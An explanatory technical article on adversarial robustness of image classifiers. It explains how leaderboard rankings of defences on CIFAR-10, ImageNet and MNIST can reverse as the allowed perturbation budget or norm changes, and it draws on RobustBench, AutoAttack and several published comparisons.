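# How rankings of adversarial defences change as the allowed perturbation grows

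## What does it mean to be robust up to a given perturbation size?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while the correct answer stays the same. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in image classifiers, neural networks that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. A network that correctly labels a photograph "cat" may label it "dog" after an attacker shifts the colours by amounts a person would hardly notice.

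Ordinary training gives almost no protection against adversarial attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, includes one undefended network for comparison. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, that network labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range.

A defence is a way of training or running a model that makes such attacks fail more often. Comparing defences requires a limit on how much the attacker can change, because an attacker with no limit could replace the cat with a real dog. Researchers usually fix one limit, measure how often each model is correct under attack, and rank the models by that number.

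### Measuring the size of a change

To a computer, a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers: 32 rows of 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Each value runs from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is then a list of 3,072 changes, one per value. An ℓp norm condenses that list into a single size:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

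The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes. People also write ℓ0 for the number of values that changed. The perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation the attacker may make, measured in the norm the evaluator chose.

If a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 250, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72, and blue from 242 to 255, the top of the scale. The attacker can change every other pixel within the same limits at the same time. Counting only whole numbers, each of the image's 3,072 values has up to 17 possible settings, and the number of possible images has more than 3,700 digits.

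The norm matters as much as the numerical limit. If every value moves by the full 8 steps, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 0.031, an ℓ2 size of 1.74 and an ℓ1 size of 96. If only one value moves by 8 steps, all three sizes are 0.031. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker who changes every value equally can move each by only 2.3 steps, but could instead move a single value by half its range.

### From margins to a curve

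Write f(x) for the label that a model gives to image x, and y for the correct one. The margin of an image is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model get it wrong, and it is zero if the model is wrong already:

$$m(x,y) = \min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \neq y\}$$

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images that the model still labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. That is the same as the share whose margin is larger than ε:

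$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \Pr\big[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big] = \Pr\big[m(x,y) > \varepsilon\big]$$

Suppose a test set holds five images, and a model's margins on them are 0, 3, 6, 11 and 20 steps out of 255. The model gets the first image wrong even without an attack, so its ordinary ("clean") accuracy is 80%. Its accuracy falls to 60% at ε = 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255. Plotting accuracy against ε gives the robustness curve, which starts at the clean accuracy and never rises, because an attacker allowed larger perturbations can still use every smaller one.

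In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) propose replacing scores at a single point with the curve. They call both the budget and the norm "somewhat arbitrary choices". They plot error instead of accuracy, so their curves rise where the ones described here fall. To separate fragility from inaccuracy, they also define a variant, the margin curve, which ignores the correct label and counts every image on which a perturbation changes the model's answer.

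Göpfert and colleagues work out how changing the norm affects the curve of robust accuracy against ε. For any perturbation, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ ‖δ‖1, so a given ε allows the attacker the most under ℓ∞, and robust accuracy is never higher there than under the other two norms. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the distance from x to the decision boundary is |⟨w,x⟩+b| divided by ‖w‖1 under ℓ∞, and by ‖w‖2 under ℓ2. The ratio of these distances is the same for every image, so changing the norm only stretches the curve horizontally. The amount of stretch depends on w, so even two linear classifiers can change places in the ranking when the norm changes. With curved boundaries, the shape of the curve can also change. Göpfert and colleagues give an example with a parabola in which the ℓ2 curve drops all at once while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves fall in steps.

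### What an attack can establish

Evaluators cannot try every perturbation in a budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *RobustBench* that computing exact robust accuracy under an ℓp limit is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, exact methods do not scale to networks of useful size, so evaluators run an attack, which searches for one perturbation that makes the model misclassify a given image. Finding one proves that the model is not robust on that image, but the search can miss a harmful perturbation that exists. The share of images that survive the attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it.

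A defence's measured robustness can fall sharply under a stronger attack. k-Winners-Take-All, a defence on RobustBench, scores 18.50% under the standard evaluation, but its score dropped to 7.40% when the evaluators restarted one of the standard attacks 30 times instead of running it once. Some models also have gradient masking, which makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist.

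Mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For some models, a verifier can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a given image, and the bound is the share of test images that are correctly labelled and have such a proof. RobustBench lists one small network, trained with verification in mind, with a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. That training lowers its clean accuracy to 44.73%. For networks trained without verification in mind, the proved figure is often far below the accuracy under attack.

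Attacks differ in the question they put to the model. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for a misclassification inside it, usually by maximising a loss L that grows as the model gets closer to a mistake:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The classic method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the loss responds to each colour value, moves every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any value that has left the budget back inside it, and repeats. Each run shows only whether the attack succeeds at one ε, so an evaluator who wants the curve has to run the attack again at every point.

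A minimum-norm attack minimises the perturbation size ‖δ‖ subject to the model being wrong, instead of fixing a limit on it in advance. It returns a distance for each image, which is an upper bound on that image's margin. Sorting the distances from a single run gives an estimate of the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, though each point on the estimate is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

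PGD's results depend heavily on the step size, which the evaluator has to choose, and the evaluator is often the person who invented the defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test with nothing to tune. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, each one only on the images that survived the attacks before it:

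1. APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss) with a step size that starts at 2ε and halves whenever progress stalls.
2. Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search towards each of nine wrong classes, with a loss built from ratios of the model's output scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant cannot hide the gradient.
3. Targeted FAB is a minimum-norm attack, and its result counts only if the perturbation fits within ε.
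4. Square Attack uses no gradients at all: it tries random changes, up to 5,000 of them, and keeps those that help.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. They presented it as a minimum test for new defences. An adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs around one particular defence, can still lower the measured accuracy further.

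### The main families of defence

Adversarial training has been the most successful approach so far. It generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

PGD-AT (Madry et al., 2018) runs PGD on each batch of images and then adjusts the weights θ to fit the perturbed batch. TRADES (Zhang et al., 2019) fits the clean images and penalises the largest change in the model's output that a perturbation within ε can cause. Both methods train with a chosen budget ε, so each model is trained to resist attacks of a particular size.

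Ensemble defences combine the predictions of several models, usually trained to have different weaknesses. They rely on limited transferability, meaning that an adversarial example made for one model often fails to fool another.

Input transformation defences clean, compress or otherwise alter the image before the model classifies it, to try to destroy the perturbation. Randomised defences randomly change the input or the network so that the attacker cannot predict exactly what the model will compute.

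Certified defences give each image a certified radius, a perturbation size up to which the prediction is proven not to change. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged these defences not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbations.

Croce and colleagues excluded from the leaderboard randomised models, models whose gradients are zero, and models that run an optimisation loop for every prediction. Standard attacks tend to fail on these models whether or not they are robust. A randomised model's answer can also change from one run to the next, so robust accuracy needs another definition for randomised models.

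### The reference budgets and the current leaders

RobustBench ranks defences at ℓ∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in a hundred classes), with a separate CIFAR-10 ranking at ℓ2 0.5. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, it uses ℓ∞ 4/255. Croce and colleagues, who created RobustBench, took these budgets from earlier papers, on the understanding that the correct label should survive any change that small. Madry and colleagues, for example, had used 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in 2018. Some entries differ slightly from the standard budget, and the leaderboard notes that TRADES and several others use 0.031, or about 7.9/255. An ImageNet perturbation can be longer in ℓ2 than a CIFAR-10 one, even though its ℓ∞ limit is smaller, because the image has more values to change. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and moving each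 of them by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 6.1, against 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image in which every value moves by 8/255.

In April 2026, an adversarially trained network by Bartoldson and colleagues led the RobustBench CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. PGD-AT had a robust accuracy of 44.04% and TRADES 53.08%. MeanSparse, which adds an extra operation to Bartoldson's network after training, was second at 73.10%. It would lead with its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced, and evaluators got the lower figure by attacking MeanSparse again with a smooth substitute for the added operation. Bunzel (2026) uses the AutoAttack figures in *VanillaBench* and so ranks MeanSparse first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

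A copy of RobustBench's tables stored in February 2026 on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page ranks MIMIR first on ImageNet at 4/255 with 59.68%, a network by Liu and colleagues second with 59.56%, and MeanSparse third with 58.92%. RobustBench's ImageNet evaluation uses 5,000 images, so first and second place are six images apart. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, attacked MeanSparse and MIMIR again on a different sample of 5,000 and found the reverse order, with 58.5% for MeanSparse and 58.3% for MIMIR. The table also omits a billion-parameter model for which Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reports 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack.

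So the order at the top of the leaderboard is fragile even at a fixed budget. Gaps lower down are much wider. TRADES and PGD-AT are nine points apart, far more than a few images or a slightly better attack would account for, but that gap is measured at only one value of ε. The five-image model described earlier has margins of 0, 3, 6, 11 and 20 steps. A second model with margins of 0, 0, 9, 10 and 10 steps would beat it by 60% to 40% at 8/255 but lose by 0% to 20% at 16/255. The curves cross somewhere between the two budgets, which can't be seen from a leaderboard at 8/255. Do real defences keep their order at the reference budget when the attacker may change the input more?

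## Why can one defence lead at a small perturbation and trail at a larger one?

Take ten test images and two defences, and measure margins in steps of 1/255. Defence A has a margin of 9 on eight images and 0 on the other two, which it gets wrong even without an attack. Defence B has a margin of 14 on five images, 4 on three and 0 on two. Both have a clean accuracy of 80%. Counting the margins above each budget gives their robust accuracy:

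| Budget (steps of 1/255) | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 80% | 80% |
| From 4 to just under 9 | 80% | 50% |
| From 9 to just under 14 | 0% | 50% |
| 14 or more | 0% | 0% |

At 8/255, the reference budget for CIFAR-10, defence A leads defence B by 80% to 50% in robust accuracy. At 12/255, A trails by 0% to 50%. The order reverses because A's eight non-zero margins all lie between these two budgets, whereas B has three below 8/255 and five above 12/255.

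An image with margin m counts as correct at every budget from 0 up to m. On the plot of robust accuracy against ε, it contributes a strip one-tenth high and m long. Stacking the ten strips gives the curve, so the area under the curve is the average margin. In general:

$$\int_0^\infty \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \int_0^\infty \Pr[m>\varepsilon]\,d\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}[m]$$

A's average margin is 7.2 steps and B's is 8.2, even though B is 30 points behind at 8/255. Some researchers rank defences by this average, which equals the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size, but it can't show which defence leads at a particular budget.

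For A never to trail B, its whole margin distribution has to lie at or above B's:

$$\Pr[m_A>\varepsilon]\ \ge\ \Pr[m_B>\varepsilon]\quad\text{for every } \varepsilon\ge 0$$

Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. You can check for it on a test set by sorting each defence's margins from smallest to largest and comparing the two lists position by position. A's list is two 0s and eight 9s, and B's is two 0s, three 4s and five 14s. A's margins are larger in positions three to five and smaller from position six onwards, so neither defence dominates and the curves cross. The margins at a given position can come from different images, such as a frog for one defence and a lorry for the other.

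A defence that is at least as accurate as another at every perturbation size also has at least as large an average margin, but a larger average margin doesn't guarantee that a defence leads at every size. If two defences have equal average margins but different accuracy curves, the curves must cross, because the areas under them can be equal only if each defence leads at some perturbation sizes.

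For a large reversal, the leading defence's robust accuracy must fall steeply as the perturbation budget grows. Robust accuracy never rises with the budget, so a defence that goes from ten points ahead to ten points behind must lose at least 20 points between the two budgets. At least a fifth of the test images must therefore have margins between those budgets under that defence.

### Curves that cross as often as one likes

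Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that two classifiers can swap rank any number of times as the perturbation budget grows. For any two finite sets of budgets with no budget in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers for which one classifier has the lower robust error (one minus robust accuracy) at every budget in the first set, and the other has the lower robust error at every budget in the second.

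Their proof puts all the data on a line. Suppose the first set is {4, 12} and the second is {8, 16}. Every image of class 0 lies to the left of −16, and every image of class 1 lies to the right of 16. Classifier L has its boundary at −16 and classifier R has its boundary at 16, so both label everything correctly. L's boundary is more than 32 away from every class 1 image, so an attacker with a budget of 16 or less can fool L only on class 0. Likewise, the attacker can fool R only on class 1. Moving the class 0 images therefore changes only L's curve in this range, and the two curves can be designed separately.

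Now place the images so that the classifiers take turns losing some:

- one-seventh of the data in class 0, at distance 2 from L's boundary
- two-sevenths in class 1, at distance 6 from R's boundary
- two-sevenths in class 0, at distance 10 from L's boundary
- two-sevenths in class 1, at distance 14 from R's boundary

| Budget | Robust error of L | Robust error of R | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/7 | 0 | R |
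| 8 | 1/7 | 2/7 | L |
| 12 | 3/7 | 2/7 | R |
| 16 | 3/7 | 4/7 | L |

Each group after the first turns one classifier's lead of one-seventh into a deficit of one-seventh. Adding more groups extends the construction to a longer list of budgets. If two neighbouring budgets belong to the same set, adding a budget from the other set between them restores the alternation. The printed proof has the winners the wrong way round and a wrong index in one set of distances, but both errors are easy to fix. The sets must also be finite, a condition missing from the paper's main text. For example, no two curves could swap places between every rational budget and every irrational one.

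The theorem doesn't show how often real defences cross, because its data are constructed to produce crossings and the leads must shrink as the number of swaps grows. But it implies that scores at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 don't always determine which defence leads at 6/255. They do if one defence scores higher at 8/255 than its rival does at 4/255. That defence then leads at every budget in between, because a defence's score can't rise as the budget grows.

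### A gap in clean accuracy

The simplest reason is that one model starts with higher accuracy but loses it faster as the perturbation grows. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD adversarial training. The ordinary version had 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 3.5% at 8/255, while the adversarially trained version had 87.3% and 45.8%, so their accuracy curves must cross somewhere below 8/255.

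That crossing doesn't affect a ranking of defences, because the ordinary network isn't a defence. But the accuracies of two adversarially trained models can cross in the same way. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, compared CIFAR-10 models trained with PGD at 8/255 and at 16/255. The model trained at 8/255 had the higher clean accuracy, 85.1% against 68.9%, and still led at 4/255, by 67.7% to 58.0%. At 8/255 the two were nearly level, at 46.5% and 46.1%. At 12/255 the model trained at 16/255 led by 33.6% to 26.6%. A leaderboard at 8/255 would show these models as nearly equal, although their accuracies differ considerably at 4/255 and 12/255.

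*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) suggests that bigger margins reduce clean accuracy because training with a larger ε pushes the boundary further than necessary, into regions where natural images of another class lie. A toy problem by Tsipras and colleagues, for which Göpfert and colleagues plotted the curves, offers a different explanation. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that usually matches the label, and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with the label. One linear classifier averages the weak features, and the other uses only the strong one.

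Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and each of 900 weak features has a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features reduces the standard deviation to 1/30, so the first classifier is right 99.9% of the time. But an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can shift every weak feature, and therefore their average, by ε. The first classifier's accuracy becomes Φ(30(0.1 − ε)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It falls to 95% at about ε = 0.045, to 50% at 0.1 and to almost nothing at 0.2. The second classifier stays at 95% until ε reaches 1. The first classifier therefore leads only up to about ε = 0.045, because a small perturbation is enough to cancel the weak features that make it more accurate.

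### Training that works up to its own budget

Adversarial training at a budget ε searches for mistakes only within ε, so it finds nothing to correct when an image's margin is slightly larger. A training method could therefore score well by moving the decision boundary to just over ε away from as many images as possible, as in Defence A.

Risse and colleagues found what "could be a sign of overfitting" to the training budget in two models that combine adversarial training with a penalty on small margins. The models, one for MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and one for Fashion-MNIST (the same format with clothing), were trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their robustness curves both change slope at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues report no such change for the same method on CIFAR-10 or on German traffic signs, where the training budgets were much smaller.

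Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST model against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. Its accuracy fell from 98.8% on clean images to 89.3% under their strongest attack at that limit. When they allowed the attack larger perturbations, accuracy dropped sharply soon after 0.3. The accuracy of their CIFAR-10 model, trained at 8/255, declined more smoothly.

The MNIST model's learned weights may explain the sharp drop. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer are active, and each rescales a pixel, subtracts a constant and replaces negative results with zero. Such a filter outputs zero for any pixel darker than some threshold. MNIST digits are nearly pure white on pure black, so brightening the background doesn't affect the filter's output until the change passes the threshold. A network that relies on these thresholds could plausibly fail suddenly once perturbations exceed them, though Mądry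 and colleagues didn't test whether this causes the drop.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) compared the Mądry model with their own Binary ABS, which rounds each pixel to black or white and then picks the digit whose generative model best accounts for the image. At 0.3 the Mądry model led by 88% to 77%. But its median margin, the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, was only 0.34, against 0.44 for Binary ABS. The Mądry model therefore lost about 38 points between 0.3 and 0.34, after losing only about 11 between 0 and 0.3. At 0.35 Binary ABS was well ahead, and Schott and colleagues call the Mądry model's lead at 0.3 "an artifact of the specific threshold".

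Their own model is harder to attack with standard tools, because its structure blocks the usual gradient calculation. They also tried attacks that don't need gradients, but a better attack could still shrink its lead at 0.35. A better attack wouldn't undo the Mądry model's steep fall, because a successful attack already proves that the margin is small.

Adversarial training at a fixed ε can leave margins widely spread rather than clustered just past ε. Ding and colleagues tracked 500 CIFAR-10 training images while training with PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. Some margins grew well beyond 2.5, but 37.8% of the images ended with margins below 0.05. Their analysis predicts both effects. When an image's margin is already larger than ε, lowering the loss at ε raises a lower bound on the margin, so the margin tends to keep growing. When the margin is smaller than ε, the same step lowers the loss at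 a point beyond the boundary, and the boundary may not move away from the image. Their alternative, MMA training, uses each image's current margin as the perturbation size instead of a fixed budget, and it left 20.4% of images below 0.05. Training at a fixed ε can therefore produce a wide spread of margins with many fragile images, or a tight cluster as on MNIST, and either distribution can make a defence's accuracy curve cross a rival's.

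### Training for another norm

Evaluators may also test a model under a norm it wasn't trained for. The Mądry MNIST model led under ℓ∞ at 0.3, but Schott and colleagues could fool it on half of the test images by changing four pixels or fewer. The corresponding number was nine for an undefended network and 36 for Binary ABS. The Mądry model had been trained against small changes to every pixel, which apparently didn't protect it from large changes to a few.

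A defence can lose its lead at larger perturbations when it was trained for a different norm from the one used in the attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, attacked two CIFAR-10 models, one trained for ℓ∞ and the other for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together. At the ℓ2 reference budget of 0.5, the ℓ∞ model led by 71.1% to 58.9% under AutoAttack, but the order reversed at larger ℓ2 budgets. A likely reason is that a small ℓ2 budget leaves little room for changes that ℓ∞ training didn't cover, while a larger one lets the attacker make much bigger changes to the few colour values that matter most.

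Even for linear classifiers, two accuracy curves can cross in one norm and not in another. Going from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 only stretches each curve along the perturbation axis, but the stretch factor, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, depends on the classifier's weights. A curve that lay wholly below the other can therefore end up partly above it.

Risse and colleagues draw an example in two dimensions, and an even smaller one is easy to check by hand. Let the positive class consist of the points (5, 3) and (10, 2), and the negative class of their mirror images (−5, −3) and (−10, −2). Classifier F uses the sign of the first coordinate, and classifier G uses the sign of the sum of both. Neither makes a mistake on clean data. In each class, their margins are:

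| Classifier | ℓ∞ margins | ℓ2 margins |
|---|---|---|
| F, weights (1, 0) | 5 and 10 | 5 and 10 |
| G, weights (1, 1) | 4 and 6 | 5.7 and 8.5 |

Under ℓ∞, F never trails G. Under ℓ2, G's margins grow by a factor of 1.41 while F's stay the same, so G leads 100% to 50% at a budget of 5.5 and trails 0% to 50% at a budget of 9.

The stretch can be far larger for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the stretch ranges from 1 for a linear classifier that uses only one of them to about 55 for one that weights them all equally. In a neural network with curved boundaries, the stretch also varies from image to image, so changing the norm can reorder the margins within a single model as well as between two models.

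## How often do rankings change in measured results?

Researchers can find ranking changes only by testing several defences at several perturbation budgets, which most papers don't do. Risse and colleagues checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results at only one budget, five at two or more, and five over a wide range. Three of those last five studied randomised smoothing, a certified defence that yields a radius for every image anyway, and a fourth derived an error bound from learning theory. Only Maini and colleagues attacked non-randomised networks across the full range.

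Leaderboards also mostly use a single perturbation budget. Bunzel's 2026 comparison and RobustBench both use one per track. However, *MultiRobustBench* (2023) runs nine types of attack at 20 strengths, and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) plots accuracy against perturbation budget.

Whether the leaderboard order holds at larger budgets depends on where two defences cross. If two CIFAR-10 defences cross at 3/255, their order at the reference budget of 8/255 may still hold at every larger budget. If they cross at 12/255, the leaderboard order is wrong for an attacker with a budget above that. The size of the leads also matters. Many evaluations use 1,000 test images, so a lead of half a percentage point is five images.

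### Two early comparisons

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested 16 models with 15 attacks. Eight models were for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, and each set included one undefended network. For attacks that need a fixed budget, they used a binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack fooled the model on each image. This gave them a full curve across budgets for each model and attack.

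Their main example of a reversal compares PGD-AT with TRADES, both trained at 8/255. On clean images, PGD-AT was more accurate (87.3% to 84.9%). At 8/255, TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3% under the basic iterative method, an attack very similar to PGD. TRADES was still ahead at 0.05, or about 13/255, but behind at 0.15. The two accuracy curves therefore cross at least twice, once below 8/255 and once above it.

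A budget of 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times the reference. The same attack had already fooled PGD-AT on half of the images within a distance of 0.030, and TRADES within 0.037. A budget of 0.15 is four to five times those distances, so probably few images are left to separate the two models. It is also unclear whether a ranking at this budget matters, because that depends on whether the original labels still fit the altered images, which Dong and colleagues didn't test.

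The largest rank changes in their CIFAR-10 results happen between clean images and 8/255. Convex, a certified defence trained at 2/255, had the lowest clean accuracy of the eight models (66.3%) but the third-highest accuracy at 8/255 (34.3%). ADP, an ensemble, fell from first to fifth. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained network with added denoising layers was the most robust of the eight under white-box attacks (those that use the model's internals), although four of the others had higher clean accuracy.

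Risse and colleagues found more reversals in 2020, using small CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They attacked the networks with PGD. Converted from robust error to robust accuracy, their results were:

| Method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| MMR + AT | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| KW | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| MMR-UNIV | 46% | 26% | 9% |
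| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |

AT is PGD adversarial training. KW, named after Wong and Kolter, minimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss, as Convex does. MMR + AT combines adversarial training with a penalty on small margins, and MMR-UNIV penalises small margins in ℓ∞ and ℓ1 at once.

AT is the most accurate of the four robust methods at 1/255 and the least accurate at 8/255. It goes from five points ahead of KW to 19 behind, and from four points ahead of MMR + AT to eight behind. These two reversals are clear because the gaps are at least four points at both perturbation sizes. Two other pairs also change order, but KW and MMR + AT are only one point apart at 1/255, and AT and MMR-UNIV are only one point apart at 8/255.

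Nearly all of these changes in ranking happen below 4/255. Between 4/255 and 8/255 the only change is the one-point swap between AT and MMR-UNIV. The table stops at the reference budget, but 8/255 was already a large perturbation for at least some of these networks, since the MMR + AT network was trained at 2/255. Even the best of the five fails on 73% of images at 8/255, compared with about 26% for the current RobustBench leader, so the results may not carry over to stronger defences.

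### Thirty models at ten budgets

The broadest test so far is from July 2026. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models, mostly from RobustBench, at ten perturbation budgets, with 1,000 images per dataset. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five ranks across the budgets. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two ranks.

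Those counts can exaggerate how unstable rankings are, because they include rank changes both below and above the reference budget and count swaps between nearly equal models like any other. At ℓ∞ 4/255, the ImageNet reference, the top three models scored 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0%. First and third place differ by only nine images out of 1,000, so a model can move two ranks with hardly any change in its relative robustness.

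The ℓ2 count also mixes models trained for ℓ2 attacks with models trained only for other norms. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, four were trained for ℓ2 alone and one for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together. The other 15 were not trained for ℓ2 at all (12 were trained for ℓ∞, two for ℓ0 and one for ℓ1).

The published scores make it possible to separate the two. Scionis and colleagues also give each model a Defense Optimality Index, which is its average margin as a share of the best that the whole pool achieves. If one model has the higher accuracy at the reference budget and another has the larger average margin, their curves must cross somewhere. The table compares the two orders for selected models under ℓ2, using the accuracy that the study's own attacks gave at 0.5:

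| Model | Trained for | Accuracy at ℓ2 0.5 | Rank at 0.5 | Rank by average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | ℓ2 | 77.1% | 1 | 1 |
| C2 | ℓ2 | 73.4% | 2 | 4 |
| C13 | ℓ2 | 73.3% | 3 | 2 |
| C5 | ℓ2 | 70.4% | 4 | 5 |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 70.3% | 5 | 8 |
| C4 | ℓ∞ | 70.1% | 6 | 9 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 62.2% | 14 | 3 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 15 | 7 |

The four ℓ2 models take the top four places at the reference budget and four of the top five by average margin. Among them, only C2 and C13 swap places, and their results at 0.5 differ by only one image. C8 and C9, the two models whose training included ℓ1, account for the large changes in rank.

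Pairs of models also change order more often under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞. Excluding the three models that score below 8% at both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ reference budgets leaves 17 of the 20 models, which form 136 pairs. Under ℓ2, 28 pairs have one order at 0.5 and the opposite order by average margin, and 19 of them involve C8 or C9. Under ℓ∞, only four pairs change order between the reference budget and average margin, and no model moves more than two places. These are minimum counts of crossings, because two curves can cross without changing which model has the larger average margin.

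Changing the norm moves models much further in the ranking. By average margin, C8 is first under ℓ1, third under ℓ2 and 16th under ℓ∞, while C6, a model trained for ℓ∞, is first under ℓ∞ and 16th under ℓ2. Risse and colleagues had found a smaller example in their networks, where a model trained for ℓ2 beat MMR-UNIV at ℓ∞ 2/255 but lost to it at ℓ2 0.1. These reversals are a separate problem from rankings that change as the budget grows within one norm.

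### Reversals above the reference budget in ℓ∞

For ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues show one pair of models that changes order beyond the reference budget, and they say it is the only case they observed. Both are ImageNet models trained for ℓ∞. I3 clearly leads I1 at 4/255, by 54.1% to 45.3%, but falls behind at a larger budget. Their indices are almost equal, at 75.0% for I3 and 74.1% for I1, so I1 makes up most of its deficit at other budgets.

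The same data may contain other cases. On CIFAR-10, C6 is third at 8/255 with 66.7%, behind C4 with 67.9% and C19 with 67.8%, but has the largest average margin of all. C17 is behind C20 at 8/255, with 62.6% against 64.7%, but has the larger average margin. On ImageNet, I3 is first at 4/255 but fourth by average margin. The defences in each of these pairs must change order at least once, though possibly below the reference budget.

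All of these pairs except I3 and I1 were within about three points of each other at the reference budget. Larger leads held up better. C6 led C9 by about 31 points at ℓ∞ 8/255, and Scionis and colleagues found C6 ahead at every perturbation size. The comparison is uneven because C9 had to defend against three norms at once, but it shows that a large lead at the reference budget can hold over the whole curve.

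The attack pool limits what these results can establish because it contains only gradient-based attacks. A model with gradient masking could look more robust than it is, and a stronger attack could lower one model's curve more than another's.

### Reversals below the reference budget

Two other recent papers test several budgets with AutoAttack, and in both of them large reversals are common below 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, trained five kinds of defence with the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and repeated each experiment five times. Differences in norm, training budget or attack therefore can't explain the changes of order. These are the average accuracies of their ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10:

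| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIP-AT | 77.7% | 72.4% | 60.2% | 35.1% |
| PART | 75.3% | 70.3% | 58.8% | 34.9% |
| FAT | 72.8% | 65.3% | 49.9% | 23.0% |
| TRADES | 69.0% | 62.1% | 48.5% | 25.1% |
| PGD-AT | 68.3% | 62.1% | 49.6% | 28.4% |

SIP-AT, the method the paper introduces, leaves the most informative pixels unperturbed during training. PART gives less important pixels a smaller perturbation budget, and FAT trains on the mildest perturbations that still cause a mistake. SIP-AT and PART keep their places in the ranking throughout, although the gap between them at 8/255 is smaller than the variation between runs. The order of the other three methods reverses completely. FAT leads PGD-AT by 4.5 points at 1/255, is level with it at 4/255 and trails it by 5.4 points at 8/255.

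On a larger network, WideResNet-34, the new method, SIP-AT, loses its lead over PGD-AT as the perturbation grows. It scores 81.3% against PGD-AT's 80.1% at 1/255, but 36.5% against 45.5% at 8/255. This may be because SIP-AT and FAT both train against weaker attacks than PGD-AT does, which reduces accuracy less at small perturbations but leaves the model less robust to large ones.

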